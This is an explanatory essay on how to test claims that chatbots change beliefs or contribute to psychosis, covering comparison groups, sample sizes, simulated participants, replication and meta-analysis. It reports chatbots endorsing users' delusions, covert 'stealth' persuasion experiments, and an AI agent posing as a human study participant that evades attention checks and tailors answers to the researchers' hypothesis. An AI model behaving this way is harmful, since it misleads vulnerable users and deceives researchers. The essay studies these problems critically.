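Some people develop psychosis every year, with or without chatbots. As chatbots become more common, more of these people will happen to be using one when they fall ill. A count of cases is therefore informative only when compared with the number that would have occurred anyway.

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and 3,000 of them have a first psychotic episode within a year, a rate of 30 per 100,000. Whether that is alarming depends on the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. The numbers in this table are invented.

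| Rate among similar non-users | Episodes expected among users | Actual episodes among users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per 100,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 more |
| 30 per 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| 40 per 100,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 fewer |

In the middle row, chatbots have no overall effect on the number of first episodes. Yet if one in ten of those 3,000 people had discussed their delusions with a chatbot, there would be 300 transcripts in which the chatbot might have encouraged the delusions. Journalists and doctors are more likely to write about these cases than about people who fell ill without a chatbot, or used one heavily and stayed well. But chatbots could make delusions worse or last longer without adding first episodes, so researchers also need to compare severity and relapse.

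Even a higher rate among users would not prove that chatbots were the cause, because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That could explain both why they use chatbots and why they would be vulnerable to one that agrees with them.

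*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media contained coded messages about a "mission" when doctors diagnosed him with psychosis. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after that, so the chatbot could not have started his delusions, though it may have helped to sustain them.

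Sleep loss raises a similar problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of harm, some from users and others from people who knew them. Sleep loss featured in 15.7% of the reports and intensive chatbot use in 22.7%. Using a chatbot all night may cause sleep loss, but a person may also be using it all night because mania is keeping them awake. If the chatbot does cause the sleep loss, it could contribute to psychosis without persuading the person of anything.

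Surveys that measure everything at one time can't show which came first either. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) examined how people's risk of psychosis relates to their use of AI. An association in such a survey could mean that AI use raises the risk, that people at risk use AI more, or that something else, such as loneliness, leads to both.

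### Tests on simulated users

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested ChatGPT without putting real users at risk. Elaine Shen and colleagues sent messages containing psychotic symptoms, and ordinary control messages, to different versions of the chatbot. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, the researchers concluded that every version they tested gave fully or partly inappropriate replies at an unacceptable rate.

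Another team simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. Chatbots differed in how much they reinforced the delusions, and were especially likely to do so when users only hinted at them, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The review found seven articles on AI psychosis, and the other six were purely conceptual.

Newer models can do much better on such tests. In OpenAI's automatically scored evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This improvement was smaller, but the comparison was with a different model.

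All these tests measure the chatbot's behavior rather than its effect on a person. A scripted user has no beliefs to change, so a bad reply shows that the chatbot would endorse a delusion but not that a real person would become more convinced of it. A good score doesn't guarantee safety either, particularly if the test uses short exchanges. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that evaluations need to reflect vulnerable people's real conversations, which can be very long.

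### Studies that could test the claim

Researchers could follow a large group of people at risk of psychosis who already use chatbots to different degrees, since it would be unethical to assign such people to a chatbot designed to encourage delusions. Regular records of their chatbot use, sleep, drug use and symptoms would show whether heavier chatbot use comes before or after symptoms worsen. With participants' consent, chat logs could also show whether replies that endorse a delusion are followed by stronger belief in it. The study would need a plan for helping anyone who became ill.

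Researchers could run a randomised trial if the treatment is meant to protect people. They could give patients who already use chatbots either their usual care or usual care plus a safer chatbot and advice on limiting use. If delusions became less severe in the second group, that would be evidence that ordinary use had been making them worse, although the trial would have to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the advice. A company could also release a safety update to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting for it. That comparison would have to use symptoms measured outside the chat, because people might simply stop mentioning their delusions to a safer chatbot.

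Moore's and Sharma's teams both found that chatbots sometimes endorse users' delusional beliefs in real conversations. The finding is independently replicated, since the teams share no authors and studied different users. None of the five labels fits the claim that this endorsement starts, strengthens or sustains delusions, because no study has yet tested it against a suitable comparison group. The case reports and patient records make it plausible that it strengthens delusions, especially in people who are already becoming ill. There is much less evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

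## How should a claim that AI changes beliefs be tested?

"A chatbot changes people's opinions" is too vague to test because it doesn't include what the chatbot is being compared with. Researchers should state the comparison before they recruit anyone. If they are studying a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge (a fee for driving into a city centre), they could predict that people who discuss the charge with the chatbot will support it more than people who read the same arguments on a page.

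### Choosing the comparison group

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | The effect of having the conversation at all | Whether attention or time spent thinking caused it |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | The effect of discussing this subject with this chatbot | Whether a leaflet would have done as much |
| A person arguing the same case | Whether the AI is more persuasive than a person | Whether either of them persuades anyone |
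| The same information as plain text | What conversation adds | Whether the information persuades anyone |

A study can include several of these groups, and the choice can reverse a headline, as it did in the research on agreeable chatbots.

Even an unrelated chat can affect the result. A pleasant chat about firefighters might make people like public services more, including a congestion charge. For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people in the control group to chat about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

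A comparison between AI and human persuaders fails if the humans use AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not send text written by a chatbot.

A plain-text control is the hardest to build because a chatbot tells each person something different. Researchers could show each reader the claims from another participant's conversation. The two groups would then receive the same information on average, but the readers would see replies to someone else's objections. The difference between the groups would therefore include the effects of both tailoring and conversation.

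Two guides to randomised trials of AI appeared in 2026, and they differ on controls. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, in one of its 33 guidelines, giving the control group a placeholder with the same screen layout but no AI features. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials. The interviewees thought the right control depends on the question, since people without AI always have some other technology. Their view suits research on beliefs better, because many people without AI would use a search engine to learn about an issue such as a congestion charge. Both guides mainly concern whether AI helps people perform tasks, so researchers have to adapt them for studies of persuasion.

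### How many people the study needs

A common formula gives the number of people in each of two equal groups:

n = 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations. The sample size from this formula gives the study an 80% chance of detecting that effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and if the expected result is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of studies will reach significance.

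Halving the effect size, *d*, quadruples the number of people needed, because the required sample is proportional to 1/*d*². To test whether a warning halves an effect of 0.36, researchers must detect a difference of 0.18. That takes about 485 people per group, compared with about 120 to detect the original effect.

The table applies the formula to three effects from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The last two columns show how measuring opinions beforehand and using a stricter test change the results.

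| Effect | People per group | If earlier answers predict half the variation | With a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overtly persuasive conversation (0.36) | 120 | 60 | 210 |
| A slanted chat about social media (0.17) | 560 | 280 | 940 |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (0.034) | 13,600 | 6,800 | 23,000 |

The numbers in the third column are smaller because most of the variation in people's final opinions existed before the experiment. Someone who hated the congestion charge last week will probably dislike it today, whichever group they are in. If earlier measurements predict a share R² of the variation in final answers, adjusting for those measurements reduces the required sample to 1 − R² times its original size.

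Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each person's attitude to universal basic income (UBI). Without any adjustment, groups the size of theirs would give a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for the earlier measurements and other background data reduced it to 0.018, about the same reduction as having five times as many participants. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034, an identical study would get a significant result on their one-sided test only about 60% of the time.

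The adjustment can also use a language model's predictions of participants' answers, as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes. Poor predictions do not bias the estimate, because real people still supply the outcomes and are still assigned to groups at random.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims, because early false positives can mislead a young field. This stricter threshold requires about 70% more people, which seems justified for a surprising claim. The guide allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Paskov and colleagues set no threshold.

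The guide's advice on expected effects is less suitable. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 where a field has no benchmarks, which is about right for a chatbot that openly argues a case. But a study planned for an effect of 0.3 at the stricter threshold would have about 300 people per group and would detect a true effect of 0.034 about 1% of the time.

### Sampling topics, prompts and models

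A study of one topic can't show that its result holds for other topics, even with 10,000 participants. If the topic is congestion charges, the study can show that a chatbot changed opinions on those charges, but not that chatbots change opinions on local policies in general.

Suppose the true effect varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.2. If researchers pick one topic at random, their estimate of the average effect will typically be off by about 0.2, however many people they recruit. With *k* topics the error shrinks to 0.2/√*k*, or 0.04 with 25 topics. The analysis must treat the topics, like the people, as a sample, or its confidence interval will be too narrow.

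The claim should also be tested with more than one model and prompt. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use more information made GPT-5 less persuasive but did not have that effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about chatbots in general.

Small features of a prompt can also change the treatment. Velez and colleagues wanted their instructions for and against UBI to differ only in the side they took. In tests of the first draft, the chatbot raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when instructed to favour it and in 2 of 40 when instructed to oppose it. They rewrote the instructions, but during the experiment people assigned to the favourable version still averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 for the other version. Comparing the effects of the two versions would therefore not separate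 how persuasive each side's arguments were from how often UBI came up.

For the congestion charge study, researchers could list 25 local policies, several wordings of the instruction and four or five models, and give each participant a random combination. Estimating the average effect this way takes few extra participants, but finding out which model is the most persuasive would take many more.

### When the model changes

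A commercial model can change during a study. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned a cybersecurity experiment around a public model that could run code. The model then began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

Researchers should run all groups at the same time and request a fixed, dated version of the model, in case it is updated during the study. If the control group took part in spring and the treatment group in summer, the effect of an update between them could be mistaken for the effect of the treatment. An update that reaches all groups at once leaves the comparison fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product.

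Researchers should also assume that the model version they test will become unavailable. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists details that affect how a model performs, including the exact version, the date, the type of access, the reasoning mode and effort, and the tools available. Researchers should archive these along with the full prompts, the other settings and every transcript, with personal information removed.

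Transcripts let other people check what the treatment was. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, but factual claims fell only from 26.2 to 17.7. A reader who saw only the instruction might have assumed that participants received half as much information.

If a study includes a model with downloadable weights, later teams can rerun that model exactly. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a software study, followed guidelines that recommend including such a model and tested one alongside two commercial models.

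### Measuring a real change

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may report a change of mind to be helpful. After the overt conversation about UBI, participants rated the chatbot's effort to persuade them 1.55 standard deviations higher than participants rated the placebo chatbot's, so some of the 0.36 effect could be politeness.

Researchers can make their aim harder to guess. In an experiment described in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants answered distractor questions at the start and later explained in their own words what had influenced them. The researchers could compare these explanations with the participants' ratings. A more direct check is to tell some randomly chosen participants that the researchers expect support for the charge to rise, and others that the researchers expect it to fall. If the two groups give similar answers, the results probably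 don't come from participants trying to please the researchers.

*Principles and Guidelines* counts participants' guesses about the hypothesis as a threat to validity, while Paskov and colleagues say that expectations about AI can be either a source of error or part of realistic use. This distinction matters because trust in AI also affects people outside the laboratory, whereas a wish to please the researcher affects them only during the study.

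Dropouts can undo random assignment. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people left during the full conversation, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message. If people left because the AI irritated them, the results from those who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their belief, and the effect of the conversation fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

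Dropout is a worse problem when a study requires repeated conversations. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, invited 2,545 Italians to talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Only 814 completed all four conversations, and the analysis covers 770 of them. People who stay for four weeks may be unusually interested in AI or patient. The study also had no comparison group that went without persuasive conversations, so its design cannot fully support the claim in its title.

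Researchers should set a date and reserve a budget for the follow-up at the start. Otherwise they may cancel it if the first result is small, as happened in the stealth experiment.

A test should measure at least one thing people do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) analysed an international experiment on climate messages and found a correlation of only 0.11 between participants' beliefs about climate change and their environmental actions. Messages that raised belief more did not produce more action (correlation −0.03). In a test about the congestion charge, researchers could offer a real petition or let people donate part of a bonus to a campaign. Carrillo and colleagues asked participants how they would divide an imaginary €100 with a charity, which costs them nothing and is closer to another attitude question.

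### AI agents posing as participants

Some participants in an online study may be AI agents used to collect the participation fee. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The agent kept a consistent personality, and could work out a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

AI agents taking part in a study as if they were people could bias its results as well as add noise. Suppose a conversation moves real people by 2 points and AI agents by 20. If one participant in ten is an agent, the average will be 3.8 points, nearly twice the true effect. The error would grow if agents were more common in one group than another, for example because they were less likely to quit a long conversation.

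Costello and colleagues used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated users, and had a language model look for answers that seemed AI-written. In their first experiment, the CAPTCHA removed only 8 of 3,988 entries. Given Westwood's result, that low number is not very reassuring. Velez and colleagues used a stronger safeguard by sending a single-use code to email addresses from voter records. Each account probably belonged to a real voter, though the voter could still let an AI answer the questions. Researchers could also invite a random subset of participants to a laboratory or a video call and check whether the effect is similar there.

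### Can simulated participants replace people?

Some researchers deliberately use AI participants. They give a language model a person's age, politics and other details, then ask how that person would respond. This is cheap, but the answers can look realistic even when the effects estimated from them are wrong.

Li and Ji tested this with the climate experiment, which covered 11 messages and 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small commercial models predicted each person's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, with errors of roughly 25 points out of 100 compared with 23 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, about twice the error of the regressions. The errors were largest for behaviour.

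The prompting method that matched individual answers most closely made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine tests, so realistic answers are poor evidence of accurate effects. Newer or larger models may do better, but researchers would have to show that by comparing the models' estimates with effects measured in human experiments.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews other comparisons. In two large ones, simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, so simulations can help to rank ideas. In one of these, which covered 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so researchers cannot use them to determine which effects are real.

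In the most relevant test, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), chatbots promoted environmentally friendly behaviour to about 1,200 real people and to two equally large AI groups, one simulating those people and the other simulating invented characters. Both AI groups changed their views significantly but the real people barely changed theirs, so researchers relying on the simulations would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots persuade people.

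Simulations are still useful for finding confusing questions and choosing which designs to test, but testing a claim about what people believe requires some human participants. Hullman and colleagues also describe statistical calibration, in which researchers compare the simulation with responses from a group of real people and use the measured errors to correct a larger simulated sample. This can give valid estimates under explicit assumptions, but a poor simulation does little to reduce the number of human participants needed.

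### Showing that an effect is negligible

A result that is "not significant" can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. Equivalence testing distinguishes the two. Before seeing the results, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive values of that smallest effect.

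The conclusion from the stealth experiment depends on which effects are considered too small to matter. Its estimate was 0.034, with a 90% interval from about 0.004 to 0.064. If researchers had decided beforehand that only effects of at least 0.1 would matter, this would have been good evidence that the effect was negligible. With a limit of 0.05, the result would have been inconclusive.

The limit should depend on the decision that the evidence will inform. Someone worried about close elections might care about a shift of one percentage point in the vote, which the experiment could not rule out. Luettgau and colleagues set a limit in advance when they compared chatbots with internet search, but their results were not precise enough to show equivalence.

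If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 17.1/Δ² people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within Δ of zero. That is about 1,700 people per group when Δ is 0.1 and 6,800 when Δ is 0.05. Adjusting for earlier measurements of the same people can reduce these numbers.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In *Just the Facts*, the results were about nine times as likely if telling the AI to inform rather than persuade made no difference to its persuasiveness as they were if it did. But a fairly large difference was still possible, because the interval ran from 3.7 points less persuasive to 4.9 points more, compared with a standard effect of 10.9 points.

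### Repeating the study with other teams

In a multi-site replication, many teams run the same study with their own participants and publish the combined result whatever it is. This shows whether an effect depends on one laboratory or population and makes small effects easier to detect. If five teams each repeated the stealth experiment, pooling their data would cut the standard error from 0.018 to about 0.008, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.034 almost every time.

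The climate experiment that Li and Ji used shows that such cooperation is possible on a very large scale, but the main experiments on AI persuasion have each come from one team with its own questions and prompts. The AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, partly makes up for this by combining finished trials. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that, across nine trials, talking to an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But combining trials does not make them independent or correct a flaw they all share.

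Researchers who disagree can also design a study together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. Hackenburg's and Chen's teams would be good candidates because they reached different conclusions about whether telling a chatbot to use more information makes it more persuasive. They could test the same models, both old and new, on the same topics, and measure both average attitudes and the share of people who support each policy. Before collecting data, each team would write down what it expects and what result would change its mind. A third party could run the analysis.

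## How much should each finding count?

The theoretical papers on agreeable chatbots used Bayes' rule to model how a user's beliefs change. Readers can use the same rule to estimate from a series of studies how likely a claim is to be true.

### From a significant result to a probability

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After a statistically significant result, the rule is:

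odds after = odds before × power / false-positive rate

A study's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. Its false-positive rate is the probability of a significant result when there is no effect. Suppose a claim has a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3. A significant result from a study with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. The new odds are about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%.

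Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 250 are true, and 200 of those produce a significant result. The 750 false claims produce about 38 more. So 200 of the 238 significant results, or 84%, come from true claims.

If a second team then repeats the study with 90% power, a success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which is the probability of missing a real effect divided by the probability of correctly finding no effect.

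| Starting probability | After a significant result | After a successful replication | After a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 16% |
| 25% | 84% | 99% | 36% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% | 63% |

The starting probability is a judgement, so people will disagree about it. Their disagreement hardly matters after a successful replication, but it still matters after a failed one. In each row, a claim with one success and one failure is more credible than it was before anyone tested it.

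Selective reporting weakens the first step. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, models it as the share of analyses that should have produced no finding but are reported as findings anyway, for instance because researchers tried several outcomes and reported the one that worked. If that share is 20%, the 1,000 claims yield 210 correct findings and 180 false ones, and the probability that a finding is correct falls from 84% to 54%. An unbiased replication with 90% power would then raise that probability to 95% if it succeeded or lower it to 11% if it failed.

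Replicators can report selectively too. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) use a mathematical model to show that whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable. If the replication in the example has the same 20% bias, a success raises the probability to only 82%.

The version of the example with bias fits psychology's replication record better. If 54% of findings are true, about 51% of replications with 90% power should succeed, close to the 49% that did in the SCORE project. Without bias, 77% should succeed. Other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well, so this match does not show that the true bias is 20%.

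Findings can also mislead when every team is honest but only positive results are published. Suppose five teams independently test each of the 1,000 claims, and readers hear only that at least one team found an effect. Under Ioannidis's formula for several teams, such a claim has about a 60% chance of being true. Many teams have quickly taken up research on AI and belief, so a lone positive result should count for less unless there is a record of the other attempts.

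The starting probability matters most in fields where few claims are true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of the links at least three times, and only six replicated consistently.

The rule has limits. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that Ioannidis's model discounts evidence so severely that no study can provide more than modest support. The rule also treats a *p*-value of 0.049 and one of 0.000001 alike. The 16.8-point fall in the first conspiracy experiment was about 11 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a serious explanation. The remaining doubts are about its cause, its size and where else it occurs. The rule is more useful for borderline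 results, such as the one from eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines another criticism, that the model divides hypotheses into true and false. Almost any argument from a chatbot will change somebody's beliefs slightly, so the size of an effect often matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

### Why published effects shrink

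Luck often makes significant effects look larger than they are, as in the imaginary study with 50 people per group, and journals add to the problem by favouring significant results. Andrews and Kasy estimate in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) that, in one set of economics experiments, non-significant results were about 3% as likely to be published as significant ones. After they corrected for this, 12 of the confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the effect was smaller in the replication than in the original study for 80% of papers.

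Readers can allow for luck by shrinking an estimate towards what is typical of its field. If true effects in a field average zero and vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and a study's standard error is *e*, the best guess is:

observed effect × s² / (s² + e²)

If *s* is 0.2, readers should halve the estimate from a study with 50 people per group, because its standard error is also about 0.2. They should reduce the estimate from a study with 1,000 people per group by only about 5%.

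Chance therefore did little to inflate the effects measured in the largest AI persuasion experiments. Those effects can still shrink when a study uses different people or a different task. This may be why the conversation about basic income moved registered voters less than it moved Prolific users.

### How pooling works and what the average hides

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true effect, and that these effects vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ (tau). It weights each study by 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the study's standard error.

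This formula limits the influence of large studies. If τ is 0.2, a study with 5,000 people per group gets only about 19% more weight than one with 250. That is reasonable if the real effects vary widely between studies, but it is a mistake if small studies get different results from large ones mainly because they are biased.

The pooled average can be precise and still say little about the next study. Suppose ten studies of chatbots have an average effect of 0.30 SD, with a standard error of 0.07 and a τ of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. But Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recommend also reporting a prediction interval, which gives the range of true effects to expect in comparable studies:

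average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

With ten studies, *t* is 2.26 and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.78. The average chatbot in this example is persuasive, but some would have no effect or would shift people's beliefs in the opposite direction.

In a medical example from Siemens and colleagues, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved quality of life by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point scale (confidence interval 4.5 to 10.3), but the prediction interval ran from a 20-point improvement to a 5-point worsening. They estimate that the programmes would bring a meaningful benefit in 65% of comparable studies and meaningful harm in 3%. With few studies, though, the estimate of τ is uncertain, and so is any interval that depends on it.

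The near-zero average in Hölbling's comparison of AI and human persuaders probably hides a similar spread.

### What tests for publication bias can detect

The usual check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with weak results are missing, researchers or journals may have left them unpublished. Egger's test is a statistical test for this lopsidedness.

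*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lopsided plot can have causes other than publication bias. Small studies may be more biased, or their researchers may have delivered the treatment more carefully. The statistical tests need at least ten studies and produce both false alarms and misses. The paper therefore advises reviewers who find no sign of publication bias to call it "undetected" rather than absent.

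Corrections for publication bias are not reliable either. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, describe a comparison of 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication in many laboratories. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those in the replications, and three standard corrections hardly narrowed the gap. This may be because each correction estimates how severe the selection was from the same small set of published studies it is meant to correct. Li and colleagues instead assume a level of severity based on evidence from many meta-analyses. This improved their forecasts, but too many replication results still fell outside their prediction intervals.

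In the neighbouring field of AI and learning, František Bartoš and colleagues combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*). Funnel plots and corrections for publication bias cannot detect a flaw that every study shares, such as participants' wish to please the researchers.

### When several papers count as one or two

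Studies that share authors, materials, participants or models can share errors, so counting them as independent can overstate the evidence. If *n* studies are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent studies. With a correlation of 0.5, nine studies provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more studies with the same correlation would never bring the total above two.

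Nobody has measured this correlation for research on AI persuasion, but the overlap in authorship is easy to see.

| Researcher | Some of the studies they worked on |
|---|---|
| David Rand | The original conspiracy experiments and several repeats, the large British study, the experiments in three elections, the test of warnings |
| Kobi Hackenburg | The large British study, the comparison of 24 models, the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the petition experiments |
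| Joshua Kalla | The comparison of seven newer models, the estimate of campaign costs, the eight-week field experiment |

Separate teams can also share a weakness, such as recruiting through Prolific, so how much a new study adds depends on which doubts it addresses. The eight-week experiment recruited from voter records, which helps a lot with doubts about Prolific's users but much less with doubts about demand effects.

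The counterargument is that one group's large preregistered studies can count for more than many small studies by separate teams. If small teams each publish only their successes, their independence adds little. A meta-analysis of 34 published studies with 840 infants found that infants prefer the way adults speak to babies, with an effect size of 0.67. The preregistered ManyBabies project tested 2,329 infants and found an effect size of 0.35. A large study can also cover a wider range of cases than small ones, as the British study did by including hundreds of issues.

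This argument holds for chance and selective reporting. But ManyBabies involved 67 laboratories, so it is better evidence for preregistration and full reporting than for relying on one group. A large study is better for estimating the size of an effect, but replication by an independent team is a better check on whether something in the first team's method produced it.

### Does the effect carry over?

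An effect that almost certainly exists may still not appear with next year's model or in another country. If an effect has a 99% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 60% chance of carrying over, the probability of both is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%.

The chance that a finding will hold in a new case depends on the model, the people and the setting. Conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so a new capable model will probably do the same if its developer lets it argue against them. We can be less confident about people outside the United States, because most of the participants were American. We can be least confident about ordinary use, as the small effect of stealth persuasion in the field experiment suggests.

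An exact replication raises confidence that an effect exists but provides little evidence about the conditions in which it doesn't occur. Li and colleagues make this point about another ManyBabies project, which used the same procedure and materials at every site. They recommend that replication projects deliberately vary features that might matter. For AI persuasion, these features could include the model, the country and whether people chose the topic themselves.

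### Replication Bayes factors and GRADE

A replication Bayes factor compares how well new data fit the hypothesis that the effect is zero with how well they fit the hypothesis that it is similar to the effect in the original study. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can be calculated by dividing the Bayes factor for both studies combined by the Bayes factor for the original alone.

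Their example is an experiment in which golfers holed 65% of putts with a ball described as lucky and 48% with an ordinary one (*p* = 0.042). The result was significant, but the Bayes factor was only 1.82 in favour of an effect. A replication with 124 people found a difference of 2 percentage points, and the Bayes factor for both studies combined was 0.318. Dividing 0.318 by 1.82 gives 0.175, so the new data were 5.7 times as likely under the sceptic's position as under the proponent's. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of an effect after the original study should lower that to about 15%.

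The main objection to the method is that a replication can count as successful however small its effect is (Pawel and Held, 2020, *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*). Suppose an original study with 100 people per group finds an effect of 0.5 SD, and a replication with 20,000 per group finds 0.05. By the method's formula, the new data favour the proponent by about 120 to 1, although the effect is a tenth of its original size. Pawel and Held propose a stricter version that also requires the replicated effect to be reasonably large.

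Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, suspected publication bias or indirectness, meaning that the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those of interest. They can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

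A finding's rating depends on the question it is used to answer. The conspiracy experiments could reasonably rate high as evidence that talking to a chatbot lowers people's stated belief in a conspiracy immediately afterward, but low as evidence that chatbots are reducing conspiracy beliefs across a country. Counts of patients with delusions linked to chatbots would probably rate very low as evidence that chatbots cause delusions, because they have no comparison group.

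The main objection to GRADE is that trained people apply it differently. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the evidence in three medical reviews. Their agreement on overall quality (kappa) was 0.44 for one review and 0.18 for another. For the third, where kappa could not be calculated, they agreed 58% of the time. Guyatt and colleagues' newer version is simpler, but reviewers must still choose how many weaknesses make a study high-risk.

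Bayes factors are better than GRADE for judging whether a particular replication supports the original result. But they can't show whether both studies share a flaw or whether the effect will occur elsewhere. GRADE at least requires reviewers to consider both possibilities. For research on AI and belief, where chance is often the least serious concern, GRADE's questions are more useful than its final rating.

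### Acting before anyone has replicated a claim

A precaution can be worth taking before the claim behind it is certain. In a simple model, it is worth taking if the probability that the claim is true, multiplied by the harm the precaution would then prevent, is greater than the burden it imposes. If the burden is 1 unit and the precaution would prevent 10 units of harm, a probability above 10% is enough. The claim whose probability fell to 36% after a failed replication would therefore justify the precaution, but it would not if the burden were 5 units.

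Precaution is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and the measure has few drawbacks and can be reversed. Nobody has shown that chatbots cause delusions, but a company loses little by training its chatbot not to confirm delusions, even if chatbots turn out not to cause them. Barring psychiatric patients from chatbots would do much more harm, because some patients in the Danish health records appeared to benefit from them.

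False alarms waste money and attention, and can make people less likely to believe the next warning. They can also lead to rules that block useful tools, such as a ban on chatbots that try to change people's minds, which would stop the ones that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

Weak evidence of a benefit can mislead policymakers too. A meta-analysis published in May 2025 concluded that ChatGPT helps students learn and suggested that governments promote it in education. A reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of this benefit after adjusting for publication bias. The journal retracted the meta-analysis on April 22, 2026, citing discrepancies in the analysis, according to Government Technology.

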